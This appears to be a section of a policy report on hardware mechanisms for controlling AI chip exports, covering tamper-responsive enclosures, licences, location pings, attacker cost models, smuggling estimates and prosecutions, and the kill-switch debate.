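A tamper-evident enclosure can leave the response to an inspector, but a tamper-responsive one has to act before the attacker can, for example by erasing the secret keys or permanently damaging the chip. It needs a battery so that an owner can't defeat it by cutting the power. It also needs to raise very few false alarms, since a single one could destroy an expensive chip.

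A related proposal by Petrie, the embedded off-switch, would spread thousands of small authorisation blocks through the AI chip. Each block would prevent part of the chip from working until it had verified a signed licence containing a fresh nonce. An attacker who physically altered the chip would have to disable most or all of the blocks, whereas on the Xbox One, one successful attack on the Boot ROM was enough.

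Suppose a chip needed all of 1,000 blocks, and each alteration worked 99% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of altering every block successfully would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. But the outcomes might not be independent. A disturbance to the power supply could affect many blocks at once, and a mistake in their common design would be present in all of them. A thief with the key that signs licences would not need to attack any of the blocks.

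| Proposed protection | Past failure it addresses | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure with a conductive mesh | Exposed connections in the original Xbox and in servers | Certified products for small security devices, not for AI chips |
| Radio sensing inside an enclosure | Undetected physical access | A prototype tested with metal probes |
| Automatic disabling after tampering | Unlimited retries, as on the Xbox One | Several possible mechanisms, not a finished AI chip |
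| Guarantee processor | Software limits that an owner can alter | A prototype that measures a chip's power use |
| Interlock on the data path | GPU checks that depend on another company's processor | A design; Amazon's network cards do a different security job from a similar position |
| Updates signed by several parties | The PlayStation 3's single signing key; Nvidia's mistaken driver | A short outline in code |
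| Thousands of authorisation blocks | Control through one Boot ROM | A design |

Requiring several signatures would not have prevented the PlayStation 3 break if every party had used the same faulty signing software. It would have made Nvidia's driver mistake less likely, because someone outside the company would also have had to approve the release.

The enclosures are the most mature part. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the devices remain unbroken because they are strong or because of a lack of public attempts.

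Heat makes AI chips harder to enclose securely than these devices. A Blackwell B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out through air, liquid or a heat-conducting surface without giving an attacker a way in. Enclosing a whole rack makes cooling easier but maintenance harder. If each of 72 GPUs had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95^72, or more than 97%. The operator would need spare GPUs inside the sealed rack, or permission to open it.

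Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's shorter estimate covered only securing the hardware, not replacing the chips already in use.

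A manufacturer could move faster by replacing a component next to the GPU, such as the card that connects it to the network, but an owner may find it easier to separate that card from the GPU than to remove a circuit inside the chip. Updating existing firmware would be faster still, but it would rely on the protections that GPUs already have.

Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and say the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate.

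## Comparing what attackers gain and spend

An organisation that could defeat a protection may still decide that it isn't worth the money. A bypass pays when

N(v − c − pL) > F

The left side is the expected gain from using the bypass, and F is the cost of developing it. The table defines the other terms and gives two examples.

| Term | Meaning | AI chips | Consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of devices on which people use the bypass | 10,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) |
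| v | Value that the bypass adds to each device | $15,000 (assumed) | $600, Microsoft's figure for ten games |
| c | Cost of applying the bypass to each device | $5,000 (assumed) | $50 (assumed) |
| p | Chance of being caught, for each device | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.2 (assumed) |
| L | Loss on each device if caught | $30,000 (assumed) | $499, the Xbox One's price |
| N(v − c − pL) | Highest F at which the bypass pays | $70 million | About $45 million |

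Each AI chip nets the attacker $15,000 − $5,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $7,000, so 10,000 chips net $70 million. But the attacker has to spend F before knowing whether the bypass will work. With an even chance of success, F is worth spending only if it is at most $35 million.

A defender could make the bypass unprofitable without raising its development cost to $70 million. If the chance of being caught rose from one in ten to one in three, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain, even for an attacker who got the bypass for free. Raising the cost of the work on each chip from $5,000 to $12,000 would have the same effect.

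### Why a console seller collects so little

The two totals are fairly close, but the console owners' $45 million is spread over 100,000 people. Each gains about $450, and nobody would spend millions of dollars to get that.

A seller could develop the bypass for all the owners but would collect only part of the gain. If the $50 in the table is the price of a modchip that costs $20 to make (also assumed), the seller earns $30 on each, or $3 million on 100,000 sales, about a fifteenth of what the owners gain. Competitors can copy the modchip, and someone may release a free alternative, as axi0mX did with checkm8. Collins and colleagues' estimate of cheat sellers' revenue works out to only $160,000 to $915,000 a year per site.

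Some hackers work for prestige or out of curiosity, so they may break a console even when they can't profit from it. But if a console stays unbroken for ten years, that shows at most that a few million dollars and a lot of unpaid work were not enough to break it. This is almost no evidence that it would withstand an attacker who could profitably spend $70 million, so a device's record against consumers is a poor predictor of how well it would resist organisations.

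### Smuggling volumes and prices

The assumed figures for AI chips can be compared with evidence on smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so some newer chips count as more than one. The central estimate for the number of physical chips is about 466,000.

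Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

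Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because the 660,000 would be only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, although they would be a third of China's.

An N of 10,000 is realistic for one organisation. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases includes one of about that size, with H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. Two much larger cases account for more than 80% of the chips on the list.

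The $15,000 figure for v is also reasonable for that period. In one reported case, a smuggler bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for more than $103 million, a margin of over $26,000 each. In another, the margin on 4,800 chips was about $10,400 per chip. Smugglers had to pay for shipping and shell companies out of these margins.

Prices rose sharply in 2026. Chinese dealers cited in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), on the Taiwanese site TechNews, said the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by November sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Such a server usually contains eight chips, so the premium would be at least $340,000 a chip. With that as v and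 nothing else changed, the highest F at which a bypass pays rises from $70 million to about $3.3 billion. That figure is extreme because it uses the highest asking price, and nobody could sell 1,250 servers without lowering it. But a v of $15,000 now looks low for the newest chips.

Enforcement itself can raise v. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If officials close some routes into China, the chips that still get through become more valuable, and so does a bypass that keeps a route open.

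### Prosecutions and penalties

In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They allege that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In a smaller case in Florida, prosecutors said a fake property company had shipped 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

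Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over the alleged smuggling of 130 B300 servers to China and described a senior Nvidia manager as the scheme's "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports.

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Huang had long denied this. Senators asked specifically about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's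 sites. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

These cases provide only a rough check on p and L. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected, a judgement influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With p at 0.25 instead of 0.1, the most an attacker could profitably spend falls from $70 million to $25 million. But much of this diversion is detected after the chips have reached China. The smuggler may then lose future business or go to prison, but the buyer keeps the chips.

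For L, Gerut reports that the Commerce Department penalised Applied Materials $252 million for illegally exporting $126 million of chip-making equipment. At the same ratio, twice the price, the penalty on a $25,000 chip would be $50,000. A large American company can pay that, but a shell company with no assets cannot.

### Whether smugglers would need a bypass

Most of the alleged schemes relied on deceiving people. In one case, prosecutors say, three people faked documents naming buyers in Thailand, and a supplier's checks stopped at least one purchase. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate. The smugglers did not need to defeat attestation, because the chips were genuine and nothing stopped them from working in China.

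Pings would make it harder to move a chip unnoticed, but an uninstalled chip cannot respond to them. Huang told senators that servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months after delivery, and that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside all the boxes. American officials had found boxed chips at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 and considered them a sign of possible diversion, according to the Korean report *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026).

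A smuggler could also let the chips stop reporting. If they still work in China, the smuggler earns the $15,000 without a bypass, so v is only the value of keeping the theft hidden. That value may be very small for someone with a disposable shell company, but large for a cloud company that wants to keep buying billions of dollars' worth of chips.

With an operating licence, a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, so v would be most of the chip's value in China. A stronger mechanism therefore gives smugglers a stronger reason to attack it. A location system could run for years without a known bypass because ignoring it cost less than attacking it, and that record would be poor evidence that licences would withstand attack.

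*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown research centre CSET, concludes that location verification would generate leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers. It also finds significant shortcomings, which it argues have received too little attention, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

Other routes don't involve moving a chip. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, where the chips would pass an accurate location check. A US rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then began offering thousands of B300s, many originally meant for data centres that served Chinese customers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two of Nvidia's customers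 in California have Chinese owners. Attestation can identify a chip and its software, but not who ultimately benefits from the chip's work.

### What favours the attacker of AI chips

A company with 10,000 chips keeps the whole gain from a bypass, so it can hire a team and plan for several years. It may already employ engineers who understand the chips' firmware. It can also afford failed experiments. Destroying 100 chips at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million, under 4% of the $70 million. A hobbyist who destroyed 100 consoles would lose about $50,000 of their own money.

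A state can justify a more expensive attack, because it may value the chips for military reasons and already have suitable laboratories. If it doesn't care who finds out, pL is close to zero, which raises the limit in the example from $70 million to $100 million. If it also values each chip at more than the market price, the limit is higher still.

Electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are also getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 attacks on server memory had already shown that the equipment for an attack can cost far less than earlier research suggested.

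### What favours the defender

AI chips are few and expensive compared with phones. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas the checkm8 exploit alone affected hundreds of millions of iPhones. An extra $1,000 of protection would add 4% to the cost of a $25,000 chip but triple the price of a $499 console. The number of AI chips is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

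Large numbers of AI chips also sit in relatively few buildings, so inspectors can visit a useful share of them. An owner who has to solder something onto every board risks leaving evidence in thousands of places. Both facts raise p where inspectors have access, which they don't have in China.

Data-centre chips need repairs and updates, and Nvidia says it doesn't service diverted systems. That makes smuggled chips less useful, but probably not by much. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from banned chips' circuit boards and modify them by hand. A sealed enclosure would make such repairs harder.

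AI chips also have short working lives. O'Gara and colleagues put them at around three years and suggest that attackers would have to start again with each new generation. If a bypass took two years to develop, attackers would have only one year to recover its cost. The price of old A100 servers in China weakens this argument, because buyers who can't get new chips keep using old ones.

An organisation that finds a bypass has good reason to keep it secret. The bypass is then used only on its own chips and those of anyone it trusts, whereas a published console hack can reach millions of owners. But the manufacturer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The secrecy may not last, because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, according to Epoch AI, and the dealers who sell smuggled chips there could sell a bypass with them.

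### How AI changes the cost of finding flaws

The October 2026 console breaks in which AI was involved exploited software flaws, and nobody appears to have published how much work the AI saved. The effect on F could still be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bypass costs $10 million to develop, with $8 million going to expert analysis and $2 million to equipment and destroyed chips. If AI cut the cost of analysis to a tenth, F would fall from $10 million to $2.8 million.

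At a gain of $7,000 per chip, an attacker would have needed about 1,430 chips to recover the original $10 million cost, but would now need only 400. A network with 10,000 chips would have found the attack worth paying for at either cost. Cheaper analysis matters more to small smugglers, such as those in the Florida case, which involved 400 chips.

AI also makes older security records less reliable. The six consoles launched since 2013 have had about a 5% yearly chance of a break that no update can fix, or 22% over five years. People working without today's AI found most of those breaks. If AI tripled the yearly rate, to take an illustrative figure, the five-year chance would be 53%. But AI may speed up hardware attacks less than software ones. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One took millions of restarts, and an AI system can't make a chip restart much faster.

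Manufacturers can use the same tools, and they have the source code and design documents, which an attacker may need months to reconstruct. AI could therefore make firmware safer overall if manufacturers search thoroughly and owners install the updates.

With silicon, however, a manufacturer has to find the flaws before production. A chip made in 2026 may still be in use in 2030, when attackers can examine it with tools its designers didn't have. Checking the code more carefully also doesn't remove the risk of fault injection, as the Xbox One showed.

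## Comparing what the verifier can refuse and repair

A phone, console or game that fails attestation usually loses access to an online service that its owner wants. A company can train a model in its own data centre without any such service, so it loses nothing from a failed check by itself.

| Device | What the verifier can withhold | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Accounts in apps that check | The phone and most of its apps |
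| Console | Online play and downloads | Offline games |
| PC running Call of Duty | Normal matches | Everything else on the PC |
| AI chip with location pings | Support and future purchases | All computing |
| AI chip with an operating licence | Computing, once the licence expires | Very little |

Nvidia has begun to use its leverage over future business. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can set conditions before chips leave the United States. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes one BIS authorisation for data centres that requires applicants to be able to verify that chips have stayed in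 the intended country. BIS named timed pings as one method.

These conditions have little effect on a buyer who already has enough chips or who used a disposable shell company. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to use Fleet Intelligence.

### How a licence supplies the consequence

With an operating licence, the verifier can withhold the computing itself. CNAS compared such licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software and said some companies already use similar ones for hardware.

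The issuer still has to know which chips to refuse. A smuggled chip could ask for a renewal over the internet, and the issuer would grant the request unless it had evidence of smuggling. A location check at each renewal could provide that evidence. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter version in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify that it is near a trusted server. But an attacker could defeat the combined system either by faking the chip's location to get the renewal or by disabling the licence check so that the chip no longer needs one.

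Choosing a licence length means weighing its effects on honest owners against its effects on dishonest ones. Suppose every chip has a working life of three years and renews each licence halfway through its term.

| Licence length | Outage that every honest chip survives | Longest a smuggled chip runs after the issuer refuses it | Share of the chip's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 0.1% |
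| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2.7% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 8.2% |

A 90-day licence would give the issuer more than six weeks to repair a failed server, while a smuggler would gain at most 8% of the chip's life. Daily licences therefore seem hard to justify for export control, unless officials think they will need to stop chips quickly.

Mistaken refusals are a separate problem, because a large training run links thousands of chips and can stall when one of them stops. If each monthly renewal had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing by mistake, a run on 10,000 chips would have a monthly chance of at least one failure of

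1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or almost 10%. Operators already keep spares for chips that break down, so they could probably cope with this. An error in the issuer's records that stopped a whole site would be far worse. Honest PCs already fail Call of Duty's check because of faulty firmware, and honest phones fail when a verifier misses a change of root key. The issuer could let a refused chip run for another two weeks while somebody investigated, but smugglers would get the same two weeks.

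The key that signs licences would also be worth stealing. A thief could issue valid licences to any number of smuggled chips until the issuer moved every chip to a new key. If the chips had no second public key built in, the issuer might be unable to do even that. But the thief could not use the key to shut down honest chips, because a chip stops when it lacks a signature and the key can only add signatures. An attacker would need to take over or block the issuer's servers to shut those chips down. A government that controlled the issuer could do so by having it refuse to sign, and foreign customers would have to consider this before buying.

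Splitting the power to sign reduces both risks. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a licence needs signatures from any three. If each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.008%. The system also keeps working if two organisations are offline or refuse to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but any one organisation could then stop every chip. Petrie and colleagues leave this choice open, so control over a chip's rules in their design could belong to anyone from its owner to a group of states.

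### What a ping can prove

A location ping puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server:

d ≤ c·t/2

Here t is the time between the request and the reply, and c is the speed of the signal. Dividing by two allows for the return journey. If t is 10 milliseconds, the limit is about 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum (300 kilometres per millisecond) and about 1,000 kilometres in glass fibre.

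The larger figure is safer because no signal can exceed it. A smuggler could exceed the smaller one with a radio link, since radio waves travel through air almost as fast as through a vacuum. The difference hardly matters from Singapore, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from mainland China. But to rule out a chip in China, a server 100 kilometres from the Chinese border would need a reply within 1 millisecond at fibre speed, or 0.67 milliseconds at the speed of light.

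The chip's own work uses up part of that time. A chip that takes four milliseconds to sign its reply cannot prove that it is within 100 kilometres unless the verifier subtracts the signing time. But if it does, an owner who finds a way to sign faster can make the chip seem closer than it is.

Owners can always make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that this would attract attention because the calculated area where the chip could be would be suspiciously large. Officials could then send someone to look.

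The formula applies to whatever signed the reply, so the check still depends on a key that nobody can copy from the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but identifying them across a fleet is much harder. With 100,000 GPUs, even 99.9% accuracy would leave 100 wrong answers.

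### CSET's case for pings and inspections

CSET compared methods of locating chips on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who led the work with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security. These included satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, inventory software, and inspections by post or video.

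Satellite positioning is the obvious alternative, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Video has become less reliable as AI has improved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

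CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Pings can also make inspections more productive. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 data centres have lost chips and each inspection costs $10,000.

| | 100 sites chosen at random | 100 sites flagged by pings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $1 million |
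| Cost of the ping system | None | $1 million |
| Sites found with missing chips | 2 on average | 15 |
| Cost of each discovery | $500,000 | About $133,000 |

The advantage depends on smugglers being unable to fool the pings. If the flagged sites included only four of the 20, each discovery would cost $500,000 by either method. With fewer than four, random inspections would be cheaper. A simulation cannot establish how often real smugglers would fool the pings, so a small programme of random inspections would be worth keeping as a check.

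Estimates of the total cost are less settled. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under $10 per GPU if spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. The inspectors who follow up the ping system's alarms would be an additional cost, and a larger one than the system itself.

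According to CSET, pings can locate a chip to within 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart, and they cannot show who is renting it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling pings would deter. He thinks export enforcement should aim to disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible.

CSET recommends that companies begin with any method that meets its four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever methods had worked best. One organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

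The conflict of interest is more serious for AI chips than for consoles. Sony loses money when owners play pirated games, so it has a commercial reason to catch them. Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that ends up in China, and it may lose a customer if it reports the diversion. Political pressure and the risk of prosecution give Nvidia reasons to report anyway, but an independent operator would not have to choose between reporting and keeping a customer.

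### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler who cannot fake a reply can disconnect the chip from the internet, so a location system has to treat a missing reply as evidence of possible smuggling. The toughest option in the Chip Security Act would have a GPU signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but a chip that stays offline would not send that signal.

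Chips can also stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as a breakdown or storage. Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they are deliberately kept off outside networks. For these, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, points to on-site audits. Many older chips cannot respond at all. Nvidia's H100 supports attestation for confidential computing, but the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News.

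The more common these innocent causes are, the weaker silence is as evidence of smuggling. Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips and all 1,000 are silent. If 3% of the other 99,000 chips are also silent for a month, that adds 2,970 silent chips, and only about a quarter of the total are smuggled. If owners could register repairs and storage in advance, and this explained nine-tenths of the innocent cases, only 297 of those cases would remain unexplained. About 77% of the unexplained silent chips would then be smuggled.

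Smugglers could register false explanations too, so inspectors would have to check some of them. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would also help, because a buyer who left chips in a warehouse past the deadline would get a visit. Both measures need a central record of who has each chip, which IAPS recommends alongside pings.

Another approach relies on neighbouring chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they are still together, without revealing their location. If one disappeared, the others would detect its absence. A smuggler would have to move the whole group, which is quite possible with an entire shipment but difficult for someone taking a few servers from a working data centre.

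### Recovering after a break

Nvidia gives each GPU its own identity key, so it can revoke one without affecting other customers. Google could not do this with the factory keys that many Android phones shared. Knowing which key to revoke is harder. A stolen phone key usually turns up on many phones at once, which makes the theft easier to detect, but a smuggler needs to use each copied GPU key in only one place. One computer in Malaysia with 2,400 copied keys could therefore pass for 2,400 chips there, and the real chips in China would never send a conflicting response. An inspector on site would immediately see that the chips were missing.

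Revoking the key can also harm an honest owner. If a dishonest company copied the key and then sold the chip, revocation would leave the buyer with a working GPU that could no longer prove its identity. The buyer could rely on inspections under a scheme that used pings, but the GPU would stop under one that used operating licences.

| What failed | Main repair | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Revoke it | Someone has to notice the copy |
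| Firmware | Force an update | The flaw may let the owner block the update |
| Boot ROM | Make new chips and inspect the old ones | The old chips remain useful for years |
| Licence-signing key | Move every chip to a new key | The chips must already support one |

Forced updates are the strongest argument for some kind of licence. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless its owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The issuer could change the interval if the risk changed. If a manufacturer took a month to fix a newly discovered flaw, and every chip had to install the fix within three months, the flaw would last at most four months on chips that still obeyed the rule. It would remain on chips whose owners had already used it to switch off the rule. A forced update could also spread a mistake to every chip,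 so a careful manufacturer would try it on a small share of them first.

Replacing silicon takes much longer. Apple never replaced the hundreds of millions of iPhones that checkm8 affected, and a recall of AI chips would be even less realistic. Replacing the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would cost $175 billion at $25,000 each, assuming its suppliers could make that many.

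Inspecting them is much more feasible. If all 7 million were in racks of 72, they would fill about 97,000 racks. Assuming each inspector checked 20 racks a day and worked 220 days a year, 22 inspectors could see every rack in a year. The work would actually take more inspectors, because older servers are less densely packed, inspectors have to travel, and checking for altered firmware takes longer than counting chips and looking at seals. Still, hundreds of people at most could do it, while no government could inspect every phone or console. Countries would have to let the inspectors in, and China is unlikely to do so.

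### Kill switches, back doors and consent

In August 2025 Nvidia faced suspicion from two governments. American policymakers were considering tracking requirements. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* adds that the Cyberspace Administration of China also accused Nvidia of building in kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely.

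In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an Nvidia blog post published in English and Chinese, Reber denied that the company's GPUs have backdoors or kill switches, wrote that they should not have them, and pointed out that the GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises Nvidia's further argument that a phone owner can switch off software for finding or wiping a lost phone, and the maker can fix flaws in it, but nobody can do either with a control built into silicon. Nvidia's example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages.

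This is a good argument against a badly designed operating licence, because a flaw in it could stop many chips and might be impossible to fix. The argument is much weaker against pings, because a chip that fails a location check keeps working. The medical scanners are also a poor example for proposals limited to data-centre AI chips, where CNAS said these mechanisms should mainly apply.

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, fits the company's distinction. It began as optional software. The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States makes installing it a condition of doing business, though an operator could presumably switch it off and accept the consequences. Nvidia describes it as a tool that lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, and says it will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes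 that the announcement does not specify whether BIS will receive any data outside these audits.

American enforcement has given foreign buyers some reason for distrust. US authorities secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of AI chips they were investigating, according to two people quoted in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. A tracker in a shipment is quite different from a back door in a chip's circuits, but a buyer might reasonably wonder what else an American product contained.

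In June 2025, CNAS suggested a voluntary location check, using software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. That suits a Malaysian data centre with nothing to hide, but it cannot reassure a lawful buyer in China, who has no use for such proof and may fear that the same software could later do more. rebuilding.tech's plan for conditional exports leaves out China and Russia for a different reason, the risk that owners there would get around the protections.

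Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it has nothing to do with kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only avoids requiring them. Their privacy argument is stronger, because, as Transformer explains, timed pings do not reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. Collected pings could still show roughly how many chips a company had in a region and when it switched them on, so whoever kept those records would need rules about who could see them.

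For stronger controls, Petrie and colleagues propose an open-source design that any party can inspect. They also keep the system that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely as a kill switch. A buyer would still have to confirm that the delivered chips matched the published design, and an enclosure that keeps owners out also prevents them from checking the hardware for a back door.

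One solution is to let buyers take apart a random sample. By the rule of three, a buyer who destroyed 300 chips and found nothing wrong could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the delivery had a change the examination could detect. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost $7.5 million. A government or a large cloud company could afford that, but a small buyer would have to rely on someone else's test.
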